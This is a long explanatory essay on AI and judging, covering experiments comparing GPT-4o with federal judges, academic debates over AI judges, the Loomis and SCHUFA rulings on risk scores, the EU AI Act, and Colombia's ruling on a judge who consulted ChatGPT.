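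Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the sympathetic portrait did not. The federal judges responded to the portrait and not to the precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success. They describe it as a formalist, a judge who applies the legal rule and disregards everything else.

GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the human judges did, which could mean that it was the better judge. But students in the same experiment also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and most people would not want students as judges. Posner and Saran don't decide whether GPT-4o was the better judge, and they suspect that the answer depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is. The result also creates a difficulty for Volokh's test, because whoever selects the panel may determine the outcome.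 A panel of law students might prefer GPT-4o's opinions, while a panel of retired federal judges might prefer those of their former colleagues.

The experiment is limited evidence for either conclusion. The 31 judges were split among four versions of one unusual case, so about eight decided each version, and nothing was at stake in their decisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to precedent and sympathy.

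Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested more models on a vaguer kind of legal question. Many legal rules depend on whether somebody acted reasonably, and no precedent settles how long a shop may reasonably leave a spill on the floor. They put 25 such questions to 26 models from six companies, twenty times each, and surveyed 500 people. About half the people gave the figure they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the one they thought ideal. The models' figures differed measurably from people's but often fell within the human range, which is impressive because lawyers find reasonableness hard to define.

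The differences matter more for a court that reviews the government. The models tended to give answers more favourable to government and corporations than people did, and they agreed more closely with respondents who were white, male, older and better educated. Some of the questions concerned limits on government power, such as how many days the government may hold an immigrant in order to deport him, how many weeks police may track a suspect's car without a warrant, and how much a city may charge for permission to demonstrate. Random errors would hurt the government about as often as they helped it, but a consistent lean in its favour would make every court that used the models a slightly weaker check on it.

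The models' answers also varied less than people's, and some models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers had removed extreme answers from both groups, which probably made the people look more alike than they were. But they asked only for numbers, gave no facts about a particular case, and left no room for reasoning. Patel and colleagues call for more systematic research before anyone treats the leanings as established.

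In an earlier study, models appeared less formalist than GPT-4o did on the war crimes appeal. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used models to repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's judgments, running nearly 10,000 simulated decisions in separate sessions so that no answer could influence another. Law textbooks teach that whether someone was careless depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the harm it prevents. Both ordinary people and the models gave more weight to whether the person did what others usually do. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

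Arbel would have judges consult a model but make the decisions themselves. His example is a judge who dismissed a man's claim to a fighter jet that Pepsi had offered as a prize in a television advertisement, because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. She had only her own intuition about how the advertisement's young audience understood it. Arbel would let a judge compare her intuition with the responses of a simulated public, somewhat as she consults a dictionary, and then explain any departure from them. This might improve her judgment. But if the models share the lean towards government that Patel and colleagues reported, she would need to be careful when consulting them on what a reasonable police officer would do.

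### Could the judge stand where the judged stands?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, would object to an AI judge even if a later model passed every version of Volokh's test and favoured nobody. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be liable to be judged, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of fraud knows that another jury could one day try her under the same law, which gives her a reason for care. Their main point, however, is that reversible roles let citizens govern each other instead of being governed by something outside the community, such as a program that gives verdicts.

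In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this reason holds even if machines become better judges by every measure of results. They also connect it to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A blind panel could reward a program for lenient sentences, but in their view the program would still not be showing mercy, because mercy comes from someone who might need it herself.

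The argument is especially strong when the judge is checking the executive. If she lets the police track suspects without a warrant, they may track her, her children and her friends, a risk that a program does not face. But this exposure can also make her less independent. Volokh observes that a judge may want to please a president who could promote her, and a judge who fears the government's power may be less willing to defy it.

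Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that people value reversible roles for the sake of further ends, which AI judges might serve in other ways. If so, democracy may need role-reversibility only while humans do the judging. This reply works well against the part of the argument about care if the worry is that a judge who can never be a defendant will be callous, since evaluators can check the program's rulings for callousness. It works less well against the part about self-government, because no test of the rulings could show that citizens had made them.

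Another difficulty is that human courts often lack role-reversibility. An American judge who reviews a deportation will almost never face deportation herself, and Jellal Benslimane, who was nearly deported from the United States over a missing form, could not have sat on the court that heard his case. A judge also could not easily trade places with an airline. Role-reversibility is strongest in criminal trials, the paper's main case, and much weaker in the review of agencies, where many of the parties are companies or foreigners.

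### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

*The right to human decision*, a recent study of law and ethics guidelines, describes a right under which a person with final authority can review important machine decisions, including judicial rulings. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its supporters. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looked for a principle that would justify the right and did not find one.

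He starts with accuracy. For tasks that either a person or a machine-learning system can do, such as predicting who will commit another offence if released on bail, he reads the evidence as showing that the machine often makes fewer mistakes, though he notes that critics have questioned whether anyone can predict an individual's violence. He then turns to the wish to take part. Most criminal defendants already speak through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow rules they barely understand. Nor does he think that a human hearing always respects a person's dignity. An applicant for welfare may have to let a powerful stranger pick over her failings in public, and the stranger may dislike her. She might prefer a machine. Even mercy gives her no right to a human, he argues, because mercy is something to which nobody is entitled. (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could accept this,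 since they claim only that a legal system needs room for mercy.)

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because a conscientious official looked into it. Huq grants that human review helped her, but objects that a right to it could harm more people than it helps, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from mandatory sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers likewise found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision"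 that people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes this shift in focus from who makes a decision to how well it is made.

The probation studies give strong reason to doubt that putting a person in the loop always improves a system. The sentencing example is less clear. It is wrong for a defendant's sentence to depend on which judge he draws, but the old guidelines could have been uniformly too harsh, in which case more varied sentences would not mean more error.

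Huq also limits his argument to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which past data allow good predictions, which he says excludes many matters now tried in court. He accepts that causal and moral questions may not suit a machine that finds correlations. Whether an agency had good enough reason to ground the airline's planes is partly a question of that sort, and no later event will show whether the court got it right, whereas people may learn whether a released prisoner reoffended. The language models that courts now use can at least discuss causes and reasons, which the prediction tools of 2020 could not, but their answers to such questions still can't be checked against a later outcome.

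Huq also asks what the person affected can claim for herself, whereas everyone else also has a stake when a court reviews the executive. In a footnote, he considers the view that the law has a moral claim on citizens only if they can take part in its decisions as equals. He doesn't find it compelling, but admits that he offers no full theory of the state's legitimacy to refute it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) attack a premise that Huq and Volokh share, that machines would be an improvement because people decide so badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that such comparisons between people and machines leave out.

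### Rule by algorithm, and judges who change with their tools

The Irish philosopher John Danaher raised a broader worry in his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, his term for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain the decisions that govern people. He argues that public decisions need more than good results to be legitimate. People must also be able to understand the decisions and take part in making them, and he thinks relying on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. This resembles a familiar argument against rule by experts, that even if a committee of economists knew best, citizens could reasonably refuse to obey policies whose grounds they could not assess. Danaher thinks the technology's benefits may be too great to give up, so he does not recommend simply resisting it, but he doubts that any accommodation would fully restore what people lose.

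Huq argues that a defendant without legal training may find the criminal courts as baffling as any algorithm, and that nobody can look inside a judge's head. Volokh argues that his AI judge would explain itself in writing more often than human judges do. Both have a point against the claim that people currently understand the decisions that govern them, but Danaher's concern is whether anybody can understand them. A baffled defendant can hire a lawyer who understands the court, and an appeal judge can test the ruling's grounds. If an AI judge's opinion were persuasive but unconnected to how the program reached the result, the lawyer could attack the opinion but would still not know what decided the case.

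Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, are more concerned about how AI judging would change people's idea of justice. They distinguish "equitable justice", in which judges use moral discretion in the individual case, from "codified justice", which puts standard treatment first. AI adjudication is efficient and at least appears impartial. They expect it to push legal culture towards codified justice and then to gain support from that shift, especially in criminal and appeal cases, where discretion has mattered most. They also expect the legal system to become harder to understand and more alienating.

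If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, Volokh's test becomes partly circular. Years of reading machine-written opinions would have helped form his evaluators' standards, and a formalist program might pass because the evaluators had become formalist too. Huq, writing about a different question, remarks that our children may find ordinary what strikes us as dehumanising. He means this as a reason not to give too much weight to today's discomfort, but it describes the sort of change that Re and Solow-Niederman fear.

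One answer is that the change might be for the better. Posner and Saran's judges responded to how likeable a defendant was, and many people would prefer a court that didn't. Volokh adds that authorities could replace AI judges every three years, and that the evaluators who choose the new ones could bring newer values. It is still unclear who would notice if the change went wrong. One precaution is to keep the gravest cases for humans, as Volokh's council would, but *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* warns that dividing the work between people and machines creates other problems. One is probably training, because judges learn on routine cases. Volokh acknowledges that reliance on AI could leave far fewer people who know the law.

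### What a check on the executive requires

Volokh and Huq ultimately ask only for good decisions, although they measure quality differently. If they are right, a human judge is worth keeping only while she improves the results. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, said this is easier to accept in medicine, where success can be measured fairly objectively and a patient has little reason to prefer a human doctor to a more accurate machine. In law, a just result depends partly on a fair procedure, so people cannot compare two courts by their results alone.

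Measuring accuracy also doesn't address who controls the judge. Volokh suggests that elected politicians, including the president, might choose AI judges after seeing how they decide test cases. He sees little need for life tenure, since a program has no job to protect. A program wouldn't rule for the president out of fear, but it could still be replaced at the next selection if it kept ruling against the president, or kept if it approved the president's orders. A president could even submit a draft of next month's emergency order as a test case and support whichever program upheld it. Presidents choose human judges too, but those judges then serve for life and sometimes disappoint the president who chose them. Volokh suggests staggered eighteen-year terms for the panel of evaluators, which would help. The panel would then need the independence that federal judges have now, and much of the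 check on the executive would depend on the panel.

To meet Danaher's objection, a human must be able to answer for the decision, which means understanding its grounds well enough to defend or correct them. The people affected must also be able to challenge those grounds. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A judge who uses a machine's draft can meet Danaher's objection if she has checked the draft and could explain it to an appeal court without the software, but not if she has only signed it.

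The role-reversibility argument and Kerr and Mathen's objection both imply that a person must reach the conclusion on grounds she accepts. Re and Solow-Niederman's concern for moral discretion implies this too, in a more limited way, because a judge cannot exercise that discretion if she only approves the standard answer. A judge can satisfy all of these critics without writing the opinion herself, if she dictates the result and the main reasons to a clerk, as an old-fashioned judge would, or to a program.

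These arguments imply that humans must cast the votes in a legislature but need not draft the laws. No panel could score a budget vote for accuracy, because the vote is supposed to express what the voters' representatives want. A member will also usually have to live under the law she passes.

In Volokh's sequence, the important change for a judge comes well before AI replaces her, when the software starts to propose results. If she gives the software the result and her reasons and it writes them up, the decision is still hers. If the software proposes the result, the decision may become hers if she works through the case again, but she may merely fail to object. Having the software propose results saves far more time and will tempt an overloaded court. A court could require its judges to note a provisional view before they open the software's proposal, or to read drafts for both sides. Either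 rule would take back some of the time saved, which the judge would spend on the work that makes her ruling an independent check.

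## When a score becomes the decision: the Loomis and SCHUFA rulings

Well before language models could draft opinions, courts had to deal with software that informed decisions. Many American judges who set bail or sentence offenders receive a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge reads it along with the rest of the file, and nobody can see how much it influenced the decision. Wisconsin's highest court and the European Union's have both ruled on how much influence a score may have. The Wisconsin court relied on what the sentencing judge said about the case before it, while the European court looked at what lenders usually did with credit scores.

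### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentencing

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five crimes connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He said he had only driven the car after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A corrections officer's presentence report included an assessment by COMPAS, a program from a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS compares an offender's criminal file and interview answers with data on other offenders, then scores the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

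The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

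Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that a score built from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him on every point. It accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, and a tool that ignored the difference would give inaccurate scores for both.

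The justices replied to the secrecy objection that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. But a score can also be wrong because it gives a correct entry too much weight, and Loomis could not find out how much those arrests had added to his score or argue that they had added too much. His expert witness testified that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

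The justices dealt with the objection about group data by limiting how judges may use a score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. She may consider it in assessing whether the offender can safely live under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry several warnings: the method is secret, the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, no study has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

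Loomis's judge had not seen this full list. But he had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Why the Wisconsin test is easy to pass

The ruling depends heavily on the judge's account of his reasoning. He gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, when a different answer would have put that sentence at risk. He may also have been sincere but mistaken. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, points to anchoring, the tendency of available evidence, however weak, to pull later judgments towards it. Someone who has read "high risk" on a chart can't easily tell what he would have thought without it.

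Showing that other factors support a sentence is also easier than it sounds. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years on the two charges, so his record and the seriousness of the crime could probably have justified four, six or nine years in prison. If the judge had raised the sentence from four years to six because of the score, the other factors would still have supported it.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to sharpen the test by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. But if judges give the score any weight, it will sometimes decide a close case. If that counts as reliance, judges may consider the score only when it makes no difference. If it doesn't, the ban seems to forbid little more than basing a sentence on the score alone.

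The Harvard comment argues that the written warnings are unlikely to help much. They tell a judge to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be, and she cannot inspect the method. Some states also require risk assessments at sentencing, which suggests to her that the tools are reliable. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. This would at least give an appeal court something to examine, though a judge can say little about the weights in a formula she isn't allowed to see. The Harvard comment goes further and raises the option of excluding tools with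 secret methods.

### The German credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that it made no decisions itself, because its customers chose whom to lend to.

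The argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the bank's staff made the decision, SCHUFA's software fell outside the rule. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against the company. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

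In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation, and no person took part in this one. The score also had to affect OQ significantly, and on this point the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is an automated decision, which the law prohibits unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards.

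The CJEU also wanted to close a loophole that would have let two organisations share a decision without either having to explain it. Under SCHUFA's reading of the law, a refused borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it had made no decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A court that buys risk scores from a company is in much the same position as the bank.

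This test has an advantage over Wisconsin's because it doesn't require anyone to believe a loan officer who says she made up her own mind. Its weakness is that "strongly" is vague. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the CJEU did not say whether refusal in 70 percent of cases would be. The company's legal position also depends on how its customers behave, and it may not know how they do.

Using agreement to measure dependence has a deeper problem. Suppose a judge's decisions match a program's recommendations in 95 of 100 bail cases because most of the defendants are plainly harmless. She may have thought hard about every case. Another judge might overrule the program in 30 cases that interest her and accept its recommendations in the other 70 with little thought. A test based on how often judges follow the program would rate the first judge as more dependent.

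Under the European approach, Loomis's case would have depended on how often Wisconsin judges gave probation to people with high scores, a figure the opinion doesn't include. OQ's bank could have replied, under the Wisconsin approach, that her income alone justified the refusal. The comparison is limited because OQ's case concerned a private loan, and a separate EU directive covers personal data in criminal proceedings. But the two rulings depend on different evidence, and a careful court would want both the judge's reasons in the case and a record of her decisions across many cases.

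### The right to an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost her ten euros a month and her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the score alone could not explain the refusal.

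According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The legal news service MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can tell which of their personal data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

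Loomis got much less. He could correct his answers, but Northpointe was able to keep its method secret without any court weighing its claim of secrecy against his liberty. With an explanation of the European kind, he might have learned, for example, that the score depended mainly on arrests from his youth. His lawyer could then have argued that those arrests were poor evidence of what he was like now. To learn how the score affected the judge, he would still have needed the judge's honest reasons.

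### What the EU AI Act requires of court software

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the first of these laws to deal specifically with software for judges. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. This covers programs that draft rulings as well as those that give scores. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. It also says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. A Colombian judge's use of ChatGPT showed how hard it can be to tell whether AI is supporting a judge or replacing one.

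Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A judge with the time and training to do all this is in a much better position than one who has only read Wisconsin's warnings. But Article 14 mostly secures the ability to oversee. If a judge could override the system's drafts but never does, that alone does not show that the developer broke the rule.

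The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. Developers may be tempted to describe much legal drafting as preparation, which is roughly how SCHUFA described its scores. Annex III does not list software that helps legislators read or draft bills.

The high-risk duties do not bind courts or their suppliers yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including judicial software, and to August 2028 for the others.

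### What judges do with scores

Most of the evidence suggests that scores do not strongly influence judges, though both rulings assume that scores can strongly influence the people who use them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, mostly from the United States and published between 2010 and 2025. It concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Most of the tools are simple statistical formulas, much older in design than language models.

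In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), one of the largest studies of its kind. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased somewhat.

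Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who did not need to go to prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in a 2024 paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over time. If judges had followed it consistently, fewer people would have been imprisoned and reoffending would have risen slightly, a result close to what the legislature had wanted. That estimate is tentative, because nobody knows what imprisoned people would have done if released. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that they would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, although judges may have imprisoned them for good reasons that the score left out.

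In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first field trial that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. The trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that combines nine factors. When the judge saw the score, he or she followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. But the trial found no significant difference between cases with and without the score in how often the decision was too harsh or too lenient, as measured by later offending.

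The 70 percent figure sounds like heavy reliance, but it includes every case in which the judge would have made the same choice anyway. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, separate the two. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability that she follows the tool when she would otherwise have decided differently. If she would have agreed with it in 60 of 100 cases and follows it in 70, it changed her mind in ten of the 40 cases where they differed, a responsiveness of 25 percent. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

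Raji and Liu also doubt that the trial shows what would happen if a court fully adopted the tool. Only one judge took part, and the score appeared only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score she gets for only half of them, but come to depend on it if she got it for everyone. A judge may also start ignoring the tool if it flags more people as high-risk than she can act on, or if she sees it make mistakes. The trial's result could therefore understate the effect of full adoption.

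"Modest" may also understate some of the other findings. An earlier analysis of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent (an odds ratio of 0.63). In a court that had locked up half of its defendants, that would lower the share to about 39 percent, which is not a small change for the people concerned. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysts rated the evidence as weak. The randomised trial deserves more trust, even though it involved only one judge.

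### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws like Article 14 can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to provide it. They defer to the software when they should not, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision less accurate. The policies then legitimize tools that a government might otherwise have had to abandon, and let it blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

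*Loomis* fits this account quite well. The justices were ruling on a tool that they did not understand and that its makers would not explain. They allowed its use because a judge would be there to discount its score, although they had no evidence that judges could do this.

Judges often overrule scores. If Virginia's judges followed the tool less and less, they were not rubber-stamping it, and the human check seems to have worked as intended. This is a good reply to the prediction that judges will simply obey the machine, but it does not answer Green's other claim, that people overrule software badly. Testing that claim requires looking at which recommendations judges rejected.

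Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a program's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data, such as age and past convictions. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the program never receives, such as signs of real remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant manner. A judge's override improves the prediction if it comes from U and makes it worse if it comes from ε, but an outside observer can't tell which it came from.

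The studies contain both kinds. One compared the overrides of 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. In another study, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent, apparently because a minor current charge distracted them from a bad record. In Virginia, black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice and their other characteristics would explain. In Dane County, however, a later analysis found that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge and imposed cash bail needlessly.

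Judges sometimes depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to prediction. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants, which looks like a mistake as forecasting because they are more likely than older ones to reoffend. But many people think a nineteen-year-old deserves less punishment than a forty-year-old, and a risk score does not measure what a defendant deserves. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that COMPAS was not designed to serve all the purposes of a sentence.

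A judge who ignores the software can still depend on other people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study which found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Prosecutors belong to the executive, so a judge who overrides the score because the prosecutor wants her to is a weaker check on the government than one who follows the score after reading the file.

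Green seems right that a legal power to override proves very little, but his conclusion that people mostly cannot oversee these tools is too broad for judges, some of whom clearly improve on the tools' recommendations. A court could find out which judges do by recording each override with its reason and later comparing the results, at least for bail, where the result is whether the defendant returns to court. His demand for evidence before adoption also looks reasonable, since courts have the files to produce it.

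### From scores to drafted text

These studies do not show that judges will treat an AI's draft ruling as sceptically as they treat a score. A judge can reject a score in a few seconds, but rejecting a draft may mean writing ten pages herself, which is a burden when she is busy. Research on automation bias in other fields suggests that workload affects how people respond to machine advice, and the three field studies were not designed to measure that effect.

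A score also leaves the judge to explain the sentence in her own words, and the Wisconsin court relied on this when it required independent reasons. A language model can write those reasons too. It could write accurate paragraphs on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's history, each enough to support the sentence the model had proposed. The ruling would then pass the Wisconsin test even if the judge had not formed her own view.

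The European test carries over better. A court could log the software's proposed result and the judge's own, and see how often they differed. Counting her changes to the wording would be less informative, because she might rewrite every sentence of a draft without questioning its conclusion. As with scores, a low rate of disagreement wouldn't prove that she had stopped judging, but the court could use it to decide whose work to look at more closely.

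Researchers will find it harder to tell whether her disagreements improved the rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi studied risk scores partly because missed court dates and new offences give fairly clear benchmarks, while the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. Trials of drafting assistants, such as JudgeGPT in Pakistan, therefore need another measure of quality.

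## The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

The preamble to the EU AI Act allows AI to support judges but not to replace them. A case from Colombia shows that this distinction can be hard to apply, even when the judge publishes all of ChatGPT's answers.

### Four questions about an autistic boy

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, had to decide an appeal about a boy's medical costs. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) later reviewed his ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), which calls the boy Emilio and his mother Blanca to protect their privacy. Emilio is autistic. Blanca, a single mother without steady work, had asked his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for transport to it. She then filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. The insurer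 replied that autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the exemption for disabled people did not cover Emilio, and that no doctor had ordered the transport. A municipal judge ruled for Blanca in December 2022, and the insurer appealed with the same arguments.

Padilla upheld the ruling on 30 January. He reasoned that the insurer had not shown that Blanca could afford the costs, and that the fees were a barrier to Emilio's care. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for his decision. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fee is a barrier to healthcare, and whether the Corte Constitucional had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers supported Emilio, though ChatGPT added to one of them that every case is unique. Padilla copied the questions and answers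 into his ruling.

The judge wrote that he wanted ChatGPT to save time on drafting, once its information had been checked, and not to replace a judge's decision. He told a radio station much the same in an interview quoted by La Página, a news site. ChatGPT's answers added little. The first cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the source of the exemption, but the Corte Constitucional later based it on two other laws and a decree. The last mentioned favourable precedents but did not name one.

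### What the Corte Constitucional decided

The Corte Constitucional passed over the case in April 2023, but took it up in June after two of its justices and the national ombudsman's office pressed for review. It heard from Padilla, universities, digital rights groups and OpenAI, and ruled in August 2024.

Colombians have a right to a "natural judge", an independent and impartial judge whom the law assigned to the case in advance. The justices held that this judge must be human. The constitution makes no provision for a machine, and it requires, for example, that members of the highest courts be lawyers and Colombian by birth. A decision that AI makes without a judge's own assessment is invalid, however simple the case. A judge also violates the right if he lets AI replace his own reasoning when he interprets facts or evidence or gives reasons.

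The justices would allow AI to schedule hearings, sort files, find precedents, and correct or summarise long texts, as long as someone at the court reviews the result. These uses must not involve creating content, interpreting facts or deciding the case.

By that standard, Padilla seems to have gone too far. He asked ChatGPT the main legal questions in the appeal and included its answers in his written reasons. The Corte Constitucional nevertheless found no violation, essentially because he had worked out his reasons and made his decision before he turned to ChatGPT. The justices faulted him for not using it fully transparently and responsibly, but noted that he had not entered anyone's personal data. They also strengthened the order, so that the insurer now had to pay for Emilio's travel to specialists as well as to therapy, and make sure that clinics stopped charging him.

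In March 2024, three members of the court's staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again. One used his exact words, another began by claiming to be a Colombian labour judge, and a third claimed to be a law student. ChatGPT had originally answered Padilla's question about the fees with a plain yes. This time, his exact words produced the answer that the rules vary between countries, while the supposed judge and student were each told that the exemption might depend on several factors. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from software changes over the intervening year and how much from chance, but either way, an appeal court can't check such a ruling by asking the model again.

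The justices used the exercise to warn that a wish to clear backlogs does not excuse unchecked AI text in a ruling. This bears directly on the oversight-lag argument because it rules out speed as a reason to skip the check. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs a faulty ruling or the maker of the software should answer for it. The Corte Constitucional held that the judge must verify the text, and that a judge who copies it unchecked fails in his duty to give reasons.

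The judgment sets out twelve principles for judges and court staff. Several are broad, such as privacy, equality and continuous monitoring. The principle closest to the dispute, "non-substitution of human rationality", restates the ban but gives no way to detect a breach. The justices also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, to publish guidance on generative AI within four months, send the judgment to every court, and keep training judges. Later in 2024 the Consejo circulated the judgment with a plain-language guide to it (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024), and that December it adopted guidelines for the courts' use of AI.

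### Does it matter that he decided first?

To determine whether Padilla had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT, the justices had the layout of his ruling and his own word. The ruling states his position, the constitutional provisions, a precedent with similar facts and the solution before turning to ChatGPT. But judges need not write their reasons in the order they thought of them, so Padilla could have consulted ChatGPT first and put its answers at the end. The justices could at least take a statement from him, which the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would usually prevent in the United States. However, he had as much reason as Eric Loomis's judge to say that the software had changed nothing.

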